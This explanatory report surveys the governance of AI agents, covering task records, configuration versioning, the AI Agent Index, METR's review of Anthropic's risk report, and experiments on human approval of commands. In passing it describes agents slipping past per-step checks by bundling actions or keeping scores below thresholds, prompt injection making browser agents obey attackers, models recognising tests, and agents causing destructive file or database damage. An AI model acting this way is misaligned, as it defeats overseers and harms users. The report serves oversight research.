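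Salas describes the work lifecycle in eight steps. The system first records the authority and facts that apply to the case, and what is still unknown. It then accepts or rejects the agent's proposed plan, and issues each task only when its preconditions hold. It keeps every attempt, including failed ones, with the evidence attached. A separate check compares this evidence with the task's definition of done, which is fixed before the work starts and specifies the evidence needed to call the task complete. The agent's own announcement that it has finished is not enough. The system then issues a verdict that lists anything still outstanding, and either orders a limited number of retries or passes the task to someone else. If a fact or rule later changes, the system reopens only the work that relied on it.

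For invoice 1182, the definition of done might require a note from an employee who has phoned the supplier on a number already in the company's files. The agent could not close the task without that note. If the supplier later reported that the account was not theirs, the change of account and the payment would reopen, while the week's other invoices would stay closed.

Software that tracks tasks in this way already exists. In *AZOWL AgentOps*, Hong (2026) describes a product that gives each task an identifier and a status such as "claimed", "needs input", "completed" or "superseded". The product keeps separate records of who may create work, which agent currently holds the task, which action a person approved, and what actually happened, so permission to request a payment, for example, is separate from permission to make it.

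In Hong's system, a task can return to the queue after one agent has begun it, and another may then pick it up. A developer may also update the model halfway through a long task. In either case, records that follow only one agent or model version would cover only part of the work.

Task records also have gaps. Prakash and colleagues worry about "agent sprawl", in which a hospital accumulates duplicate agents with no clear owner, and agents keep permissions they no longer need. An idle agent with a working password has no current task, so only an inventory of agents would reveal it. In a computer simulation by Prakash and colleagues, managing the agent lifecycle reduced incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. But they had to assume the probabilities of incidents and of detection, so the figure doesn't measure how much a real hospital would benefit.

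### Questions that a single task cannot answer

Some questions are about the model itself. A hospital choosing between two models wants to know how often each one follows instructions hidden in a document, and a record of one successful task is little evidence of that. Similarly, reading a single rejection wouldn't reveal that a hiring agent rejects older applicants slightly more often, because each rejection may come with a plausible reason. Detecting the pattern requires comparing many decisions by age group, much as Mitchell and colleagues proposed for model cards.

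The same applies to gradual change. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent's behaviour can drift over time, with each step still within tolerance. Organisations would have to compare many runs to notice the drift.

*The Khipu Problem* (Tallam, 2026) concludes that no single unit of governance suits every purpose. A safety question may concern one model, a deployment review may concern the software that runs it, and an appeal may concern one "episode", meaning a connected stretch of work by models, tools and people that leads to a result. A policy audit may have to cover the whole environment in which episodes take place. Tallam recommends choosing the smallest unit that preserves the causes and responsibilities relevant to the question, and keeping the links between units so that a reviewer can move from one to another. On this view, the task is the right unit for settling a supplier's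 payment dispute, but not for deciding whether a model is fit for sale.

Even people who want to govern the work disagree on which unit to govern. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) attaches controls to eight layers of an agent's working loop. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, calls for evidence about each action and describes companies as unsure whether to log actions, sessions or daily totals. The boundaries of a task can also be unclear. The invoice agent was told to pay all approved invoices due that week, so the "task" could be the whole run or invoice 1182 alone. That choice could decide whether a change of account counts under the "same task" rule.

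The khipu of Tallam's title is a knotted cord on which the Inca kept records. Many khipus survive, but the institution that interpreted them does not. Tallam fears that companies will likewise keep their logs but lose the ability to interpret them. To prevent this, a record should let an outsider recover who asked for the work, on whose authority the agent acted, what limits applied, which software ran, and what the outcome was. It should also distinguish between evidence the agent used, evidence it could have used but didn't, and evidence it had no permission to see. For invoice 1182, the email is evidence the agent used, and an old contract with the supplier's phone number might be evidence it could have used but didn't.

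Tallam also argues that different gaps call for different responses. If the note of a phone call is missing, the auditor can look for it or ask the employee. If the trace shows that the agent opened both the email and the old contract, reviewers may disagree about which one mattered, and they should record the disagreement. But if nobody can tell which run changed the account or for whom, there is no coherent case to review, and Tallam says the organisation should block or escalate the action instead of treating it as settled. Tallam's argument is conceptual and isn't backed by an experiment, but it points to a weakness in the case for task records, because a company can keep a record of every task and still be unable to review any of them.

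### Path rules require foresight

The rule about bank details is easy to write after reading about invoice 1182, though a careful company might have written it beforehand, since accountants have long known about this kind of fraud. But an agent can easily get around the exact rule, even by accident. It might create a second record for the same supplier instead of changing the old one, or another agent might make the change. The agent might also write a short program that changes the account and queues the payment, then run it as a single step. Kaptein and colleagues list this last possibility among their unsolved problems, since a rule that works step by step cannot detect what happens inside a step.

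They also assume that agents do not plan around the rules, but call this assumption fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own policy scores might learn to keep every step below the threshold and still reach a forbidden result.

Kamath and colleagues found that leading models can translate a rule from everyday language into the team's formal notation, but somebody still has to think of the rule. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a proposal to reserve automatic checks during a run for controls that are observable, determinate and time-sensitive, and to leave the rest to system design, policy, escalation and audit. "Do not pay suspicious invoices" is not determinate, so it fails this test. A rule requiring "independent confirmation" passes only if the company defines the term. Otherwise the agent might reply to the suspicious email and record the account as confirmed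 when the sender says yes.

This objection applies to rules that block actions in advance, but much less to records. An organisation can keep a trace without foreseeing a fraud, and a reviewer who reads it later may notice a sequence of actions that no rule mentioned, though the money may be gone by then. In some cases an organisation can only review afterwards, because, as Kaptein and colleagues point out, some outside providers give customers an agent's logs but no means of stopping it between steps.

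### Cost and privacy

A full record of a task contains whatever the agent read, which could be applications and perhaps medical details for a hiring agent, or the accounts mailbox for the invoice agent. It also shows how long each manager took to approve each request, so it is a record of employees too. Kaptein and colleagues recommend two tiers. The organisation would always keep basic information about each step and decision and make it widely available to auditors. It would hold the contents of the steps under stricter control, for use when investigating an incident. The drawback is that even an ordinary complaint sometimes depends on the contents, as with the out-of-date job description that misled the hiring agent.

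Blocking rules can also stop legitimate work. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores of all policies into the probability that a step violates at least one of them. If ten policies each return 0.1 for a payment, the combined score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which may be high enough to stop a payment that no single policy would have blocked. The calculation treats the scores as probabilities, but in Kyvvu's software they are only severity ratings, because nobody has enough data on real violations to calibrate them. Kaptein and colleagues advise organisations to try new policies in a mode that flags problems without blocking anything.

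Someone also has to keep the system running. If the software that checks each step fails, the company must either stop all its agents or let them continue unchecked. These burdens may be reasonable for an agent that makes $48,000 payments but excessive for one that tidies meeting notes. That is a reason to keep detailed task records for consequential work and perhaps only a basic log for the rest.

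### Risks that arise between agents

For some risks, even a whole task is too small a unit to govern. In a 2026 article in the journal *AI & Society*, Bohr argues that important outcomes can emerge from coordination among machines, and that governing this process with tools made for human decisions is a category error. An interface may suggest that someone is in control when interactions among the agents determine the outcome. Bohr instead proposes "coordination transparency", which combines logs of the interactions between agents, live monitoring of how they coordinate, "hooks" that allow intervention, and boundary conditions.

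Suppose a company has ten factories, each with its own purchasing agent. A supplier warns that a part may run short, and every agent orders six months' stock. Each order is within the agent's budget and has a sensible reason, and an auditor could review each task in minutes. But together the orders use up the company's cash and make the shortage worse. No task contains a mistake, so neither a better task record nor a rule about a single path would help.

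Kaptein and colleagues address part of this problem with Σ, their shared record. Their example is a bank that must keep its advisers' confidential information away from its traders. An agent on the advisory side reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may breach the barrier between advisers and traders. A policy can prevent this if Σ records which agent has seen what. Similarly, a limit on total orders could restrain the ten purchasing agents.

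Σ covers only one organisation, however, and Kaptein and colleagues leave agents that work across several organisations to later research. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, addresses that case. If the ten purchasing agents belonged to ten competing companies, no company would have the full record, and the companies might be unwilling or legally unable to share their parts of it.

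Bohr is right that reviewing tasks one at a time can miss such failures, but the task record is still useful. To understand why the ten orders coincided, an investigator would want to know what each agent had read and on whose authority it had placed its order. Live monitoring also brings back the problem of foresight, because someone has to decide which patterns of coordination are dangerous enough to interrupt. Ten similar orders might be the start of a damaging rush or sensible responses to a real shortage.

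## Surveys of published documentation for models and agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index, released in February 2026 by a team led by Leon Staufer at the University of Cambridge, surveyed what developers had published about 30 prominent agents. Most of the developers had published far more about what their agents could do than about how safe they were.

### How the Index chose and described its agents

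Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates, which they found by running research queries through language models. An agent had to meet the four conditions on autonomy and ability described earlier. It also had to be significant, as shown by public interest (at least 10,000 searches, or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub), a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer's membership of certain AI safety and transparency initiatives. It had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks. The 30 agents that passed were 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build their own agents.

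These rules exclude specialised agents and those that companies build for internal use. The invoice agent from the earlier example would not qualify, though a company could have built it on one of the 13 platforms.

Seven of the paper's authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in total, ranging from the developer's legal name to approval settings and safety tests. Each author filled in the same fields for all 30 agents, which made the entries more consistent, and a colleague reviewed every entry. The team relied on public documents and sometimes tried a demo, but did not test how the agents behaved.

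The companies had four weeks to correct their entries. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 23% had responded by the time of publication, and only 4 of the 30 agents received substantive comments. For most agents, then, no developer has confirmed that the researchers found all the available information.

### What developers had published by the end of 2025

Only four agents had agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count involves some judgement, since Staufer and colleagues say in a case study that only two systems, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card.

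The team found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Nine agents came with scores on capability benchmarks, often without corresponding safety results.

Eight of the 45 fields concern safety: guardrails, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), risk evaluations, safety evaluations, third-party testing, benchmarks, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. Of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents, 135 were empty.

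| Type of agent | Agents | Empty safety fields | Share empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 | 44% |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 | 66% |

The University of Cambridge announcement instead gave browser agents the highest share of empty safety fields, at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63%. It seems to have copied an error from an earlier version of the paper by Staufer and colleagues, which swapped the two labels. That version gave the browser figure as 67 of 104 and the enterprise figure as 25 of 40, but five browser agents with eight fields each have only 40 fields in total.

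The number of fields with no public information, out of 1,350, also changed. It was 198 in the university's announcement but is 227 on the AI Agent Index website and in the version of the paper for a June 2026 conference. Both counts have a cut-off date of 31 December 2025, so the increase does not mean that developers disclosed less in the following months. Other figures changed too. For example, the number of agents with known security incidents or concerns rose from five to eight.

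The reason for the higher total is unclear. The conference paper uses "None found" where the researchers found no public information and "None" where they confirmed that something did not exist, but the chart of 227 missing fields shows both in the same colour. The earlier total may have left out the confirmed absences, which could account for some or all of the 29 extra fields. If so, 227 slightly overstates the lack of information, because a confirmed absence is itself information. Either way, about 15–17% of all fields were empty, compared with 56% of the safety fields.

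### A card for the model, and often none for the agent

Staufer's main criticism is that developers document the language model but say little about the agent built on it. In the University of Cambridge announcement, Staufer argues that testing the model alone is not enough, because safety also depends on the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies.

A model might reliably refuse to reveal a password in conversation, while an agent built on it follows a hidden instruction and pastes the password into a web form. Whether that happens depends partly on factors that a chat test of the model doesn't cover: whether the agent can read untrusted pages, whether it has the password, and whether its software stops it before it submits a form.

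The model and the agent often come from different companies. Apart from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers, the companies in the Index mostly rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A customer researching such an agent may find a long system card from the model's developer but almost nothing from the company that added the tools. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance.

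Perplexity's browser agent Comet, one of the Index's case studies, had among the highest levels of autonomy of the agents covered. Once a user gave it a task, it proceeded without stopping for approval. The Index team found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no third-party testing, although Perplexity had published research on defending against prompt injection. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could make Comet carry out an attacker's commands.

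It is hard to say who should write the model card for HubSpot's Breeze, because HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, and the customer fills in the instructions and chooses the triggers. The customer cannot inspect the model, and HubSpot cannot foresee every way the product will be used. HubSpot hired a security firm to try to break into Breeze but published neither the method nor the results. A full card from HubSpot would still describe only the platform, so the customer would have to document the finished agent.

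Model documents remain useful because many agents share a few model families. Evaluators can examine a handful of models and learn something about most of the market. A weakness in one model may affect many products, and the model's developer is usually best placed to find it.

### What an empty field means, and what a full one means

An empty field in the Index means the researchers found no public information. The developer may have tested the agent thoroughly and kept the results private, or shared them with customers under a confidentiality agreement. The documents may also exist in a language other than English or Mandarin, the two the team covered. Only one of the five agents from developers incorporated in China had a published safety framework, and Staufer and colleagues caution that the others may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

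Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Moonshot AI's agent and Manus had information in only one field each. These counts measure how much an outsider can find out, so they cannot rank the agents by safety. One of the fields records security incidents or concerns, and an empty entry there may be good news, because it can mean that nobody has reported a problem.

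Other fields in the Index bear on whether an agent's individual tasks can be reviewed. Filling in all eight fields would not make that possible. Ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces with visible reasoning, and six more only summarised their reasoning. For many enterprise agents, it was unclear from public information whether customers could monitor individual runs. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites, which let sites verify where the requests came from. Without such signatures, it is harder to prove what an agent did on the web. An organisation that expects to investigate individual tasks might learn more from these entries than from a long list of safety tests.

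### Why even a full card dates quickly

The count of four agent-specific cards is almost a year old, and developers have published more documentation since, including Anthropic's September 2026 system card, which has pages on agentic safety. The Index accepts corrections but describes agents as of December 2025. Of its 30 agents, 24 had been released or had received major agentic updates in the previous two years, so many of the entries are probably out of date.

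Individual system cards can also go out of date. Each reports tests of a particular combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions, and any of these can change the day after publication. The developer may reword the instructions to fix one fault and accidentally cause another. An administrator may give the agent write access to a database that it could only read during testing. If the agent keeps notes from earlier tasks, its behaviour can change even if nobody alters the software.

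Customers also create combinations that the developer never tested. Nine agents in the Index explicitly let users choose among models from different providers. Twenty support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A customer can therefore switch an agent's model and connect the agent to a payment system. The agent's card would still describe the original product accurately, but it would not cover the customer's version.

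### A versioned record of the configuration

Software engineers have long used configuration management to record exactly which version of each part belongs to a release and to control how the parts change. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessadda-Vial (2026), who works at the consultancy PwC, adapts this practice to agents.

In ACM, every prompt, model, tool, policy or other component is a separate item with its own version number. Nobody can overwrite an old version. A "baseline" fixes a set of versions that belong together, and links between items record their dependencies.

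Suppose the invoice agent's baseline 7 consists of version 12 of its instructions, a named model, version 3 of the payment tool, and permission to read the supplier database. An administrator then allows the agent to edit supplier records. The permission gets a new version, so the company has to create baseline 8. If the system card names baseline 7 as the one tested, readers can tell that the tests didn't cover an agent that could change bank details.

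The links also help the company find out what else a change affects. Each item has an impact level, and a change to one item can raise the levels of those that depend on it, which can in turn raise the levels of others. Quessadda-Vial proves that under the model's assumptions this process always ends and has a unique result. It ends because there are finitely many levels and an item's level never falls. With 20 items and three levels (such as "unaffected", "review" and "blocked"), each item can rise at most twice, so there can be no more than 40 increases. This holds even if two items depend on each other, which could otherwise make the software loop forever.

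Quessadda-Vial built a working version in Python and tested it with configurations from three common tools for building agents: LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK. In the cases tested, the system translated all three into a common format without losing the information needed to apply the same rules. The paper also compares five commercial and open-source platforms for running AI applications. All five keep versions of prompts and record traces, but by Quessadda-Vial's assessment none has a built-in way to fix a baseline of the whole configuration.

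ACM deliberately separates the configuration from any one run of it. It can link a run to the configuration in force at the time, which would help an auditor find out what instructions the invoice agent had when it paid invoice 1182. But the configuration doesn't include the email with the new bank details, which came from outside, or the supplier's account number, which is business data. One run could therefore pay the right supplier and another could pay a criminal, even though both used the same baseline.

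The record could have covered the out-of-date job description that misled the hiring agent, but only if the company had registered that file as a configuration item. Most companies would probably treat it as an ordinary document in a shared folder. A company also can't record a change it doesn't know about. If a provider updates a hosted model without changing its name, the agent's behaviour may change while the customer's baseline stays the same.

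### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A versioned record can show whether a document is current, but the document's conclusions are harder to check because outsiders rarely have access to the evidence behind them. The evaluation group METR had some access to such evidence when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks from Anthropic's own models.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August 2026. The report covered the period up to 15 July. It raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment here means a model acting on goals its developer did not intend.

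Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports this estimate with eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report's limitations section includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

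Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, on 20 October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

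METR accepted the conclusion but little of the argument for it. If the risk is low because the models can't do enough damage, that reason weakens as they become more capable, and later reports will have to rely more on safeguards to show that the risk is low.

METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring.

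Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They based it solely on the internal report and did not test the monitoring themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

METR reported similar findings about another part of Anthropic's reports, which covers the risk that models automate research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 edition, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August edition, agreed that catastrophic risks were low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's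 early warning threshold.

For that later work METR received much more private data, but it could publish less of what it learned. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers of such an assessment have to take much of the evidence on trust.

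All of this concerns one company and a question about its models as a whole, so it doesn't directly show whether a customer could review a payment or a rejected job application. Anthropic also published far more than most developers in the Index and invited criticism of what it published. Outside reviewers still found a gap between the public and private evidence, and a buyer who has only a short, unreviewed card has less reason for confidence.

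### Cards in procurement and model comparison

Cards are most useful before a company buys an agent, when it has no tasks to review and must choose among products using general evidence. A buyer can reject an agent whose card rules out the intended use, or one with no reported defence against prompt injection if it will read email from strangers. Few customers could afford to repeat a large developer's tests.

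Model cards also let readers compare models, which a record of one task does not allow. These comparisons are difficult at present because developers choose their own tests. ChatGPT Agent scored 91% on asking for confirmation, but a competitor with a higher score might have been tested on easier cases. The figures would be more useful if developers used the same tests.

The AI Agent Index uses a common format, with the same 45 fields for every agent, so a buyer can see, without reading 30 sets of manuals, which vendors have published a safety test or documented a way to stop the agent. Staufer and colleagues suggest that developers could set themselves apart from competitors by publishing the missing information, which would give them a commercial reason to do so.

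A large buyer could also request unpublished test results under a confidentiality agreement, much as METR did with Anthropic's internal report. The contract could name the exact configuration that the vendor tested, require notice before the vendor changes the model, and guarantee access to full traces. The buyer could then check the specific statements in the vendor's card during a trial with its own tools and data.

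## Experiments and usage data on human approval

An approval checkpoint can prevent a harmful action only if the person who answers reads the request. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a 2026 study of developers who use software agents, describes most earlier research on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on artificial tasks. In 2026 Anthropic published a large experiment on approval and usage figures from its coding agent, Claude Code. Several independent researchers published smaller studies.

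### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

By default, Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that an automated check would make most of these decisions instead. To support the change, Anthropic compared the check with people.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. The automated check judged the same commands.

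The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The check blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked 6 that the check allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
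| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a company had used both the check and human approval, and let either one stop a command, it would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The check alone would have stopped 89.0%, so adding human approval would have gained 0.6 percentage points while requiring people to keep answering every prompt. Adding the check to human approval would have raised detection from 13.6% to 89.6%.

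A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Here people blocked about 5% of the commands that the check missed (6 of 116), compared with 15% of those it caught. If the mistakes had been unrelated, people would have blocked about 16 of the missed commands. Some commands probably looked harmless to both the people and the check.

People also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands later in a session, falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation, but unless the planted command's timing was randomized, part of the decline could also come from differences between the testers who reached 50 prompts and those who didn't. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts and may also read them less carefully.

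### How far the result carries

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own customer database is at risk might read more carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, provides some support for this. Several interviewees said they paid less attention when the agent worked in a closed-off environment, and 31% of the survey respondents who answered questions about permissions said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

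Other features of the experiment should have made the task easier. The testers knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was unrelated to the agent's work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% said they check unexpected requests more carefully. It is therefore hard to say whether the figure for real work would be higher or lower than 13.6%.

Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment cannot show how reliable any individual was, or whether people watch more closely after catching a dangerous command. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rates, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

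The company had a commercial reason to want fewer prompts. It reports that business users of the automated check complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) and that the agent can work longer without interruption. An independent group should repeat the experiment. But the gap between people and the check is 75 percentage points, so the check would still do better even if a replication found people several times better than this experiment did.

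The experiment tested one kind of checkpoint, in which a person answers a stream of mostly harmless requests to run technical commands. It did not test occasional decisions, such as those of a manager who approves two large payments a week.

### What Claude Code users approve

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. Its earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

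A high approval rate alone does not show that reviewers are fatigued. If 5 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 995, or 99.5%. A careless reviewer might approve only 970, or 97%, refusing 30 harmless commands because they looked unfamiliar and letting all five dangerous ones through. Planting a known danger, as in the August experiment, avoids this problem because the researchers know the right answer.

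Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are better evidence that they find them burdensome. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice is much the same. 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

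A company that counts approvals will not see any of this. Its records may contain a few carefully considered answers, while the agent ran hundreds of other commands under a rule someone wrote months earlier.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that experienced users more often let the agent run without any manual approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

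That may well be right, but a rise in interruptions does not show that people catch more dangerous actions. If nobody has to approve each step, a turn may last longer and give users more chances to interrupt. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption can also come too late, since a user who sees the agent delete a folder can stop the next deletion but may not be able to undo the first.

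The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so human involvement declines on the tasks that are hardest to review afterwards. Those tasks are not necessarily riskier, since only 0.8% of all tool calls appeared irreversible when Anthropic used a model to classify them.

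### Harm in flagged sessions

For the August article, Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It included only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm meant harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a company's live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

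These users were not randomly assigned to a mode. Manual approval could look worse than it is if developers keep it for their riskiest work, or better if cautious developers prefer it. Differences in experience could also affect the comparison.

Another problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. In a hypothetical example, developers run 1,000 sessions in each mode, and 6 in each cause serious harm. The safety systems flag all the harmful sessions along with some harmless ones, for a total of 95 manual sessions and 250 automated ones. Serious harm then occurs in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions (6 of 95) and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones (6 of 250). These figures match the published percentages, even though both modes caused serious harm equally often.

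Some harmful commands in the manual sessions may also have run under a standing rule, without a prompt, in which case the figure partly measures the effect of avoiding approval. The automated check ignores the broadest of these rules, so the two groups may have differed in more than who made the decision. A fair comparison would assign sessions to a mode at random and count serious harm in all of them, flagged or not. The planted-command experiment is much stronger evidence than this comparison because the person and the check judged the same commands.

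### Do people review plans better than commands?

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This seems to support critics who want to govern the whole task, since people appear to pay attention when they can see the work as a whole.

The 39% rejection rate shows that many people read the plans, since people who clicked through without looking would not reject that many. But it doesn't show how many bad plans they catch, because a reviewer who rejected 39% of plans at random would also stop about 39% of the dangerous ones.

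A developer may reject a safe plan because it adds a new software library when the team already has one that does the job. Rejecting a plan often starts a negotiation over how to do the work. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach, because current prompts tend to treat both as a simple "no".

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Asked why they intervene while an agent is working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% said it had changed more than they requested. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

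Human corrections can fix mistakes as well as express preferences. An agent that misunderstands its task has made a mistake, and the person who set the task is often best placed to notice. An automated check can detect a command that would delete a database, but it has less information for judging which of two reasonable designs the user had in mind. Asking people to approve plans probably makes better use of what they know, which is a good reason to keep plan approval even if it catches few dangers.

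In *Plan-Then-Execute*, a 2025 study, participants edited an agent's plan for everyday jobs such as planning a trip or exchanging currency, then supervised the steps one by one. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), the study found that involvement in planning does not support appropriate trust. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, so its plans may have been poor guides to what it would do.

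Even an excellent plan cannot include what the agent has yet to find out, such as the new bank details for invoice 1182. A checkpoint partway through the task can cover such discoveries, and people may welcome one. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred intermediate confirmation to a single confirmation at the end. Researchers could test whether people also catch more that way by planting the same dangerous step in a plan, in a mid-task summary and in a single prompt, and comparing how often people stop it.

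### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) combines several explanations for poor supervision. (Margaret Mitchell also led the paper that proposed model cards.) The paper argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that using AI agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research and reports no new experiment.

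Approval fatigue develops as requests pile up. A person who has approved forty harmless commands has learned that reading the next one will probably be a waste of time. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output, can occur even when people aren't tired. They may approve an agent's command because it looks professional and the agent has usually been right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a related problem called anchoring, in which people who see the AI's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it.

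In the August experiment, testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 prompts. Even if fatigue caused the entire increase, most of the misses had some other cause, such as automation bias, habits from earlier work with agents, lack of interest in a test project or prompts that the testers could not interpret. A rest every half hour might prevent the increase, but people would still miss most dangerous commands.

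Loss of skill would take much longer. In a 1983 paper about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what became known as the irony of automation. The more work a machine does, the less its operators practice and the less they know about the current state of the process. Yet the designers still expect them to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they need the most skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply this to agents. A programmer who now mostly approves code may gradually lose the ability to see what is wrong with it, and a beginner may never acquire that ability.

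They support this with studies of critical thinking among AI users, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. These studies make the concern plausible, but they do not measure whether people catch fewer of agents' mistakes after supervising them for a year. The decline within sessions in the August experiment is not evidence of skill loss either, because people do not lose programming skills in an afternoon.

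Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they have not shown that it has happened. Developers often train or evaluate agents on users' reactions. If a tired person approves a plan because the summary is short and confident, and the developer counts that approval as a success, later agents may produce more summaries that are easy to approve. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely.

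One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Anthropic's February data offer some support, because experienced users do at least change how they supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act, and that following a long plan as it unfolds takes far more effort. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve.

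### Prompts that nobody could judge

Some approvals fail because the request omits information the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). In one case of an uninformative prompt, the agent asked for permission to run a short setup script. The command looked routine, but approving it let the agent run whatever code the script contained.

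This collection contains only cases in which something went wrong, so it cannot show how often approval fails. Even so, the cases indicate that more attention would not always help. The manager who approved "Pay invoice 1182" could not have learned from that text that the account number had changed, however carefully they read it.

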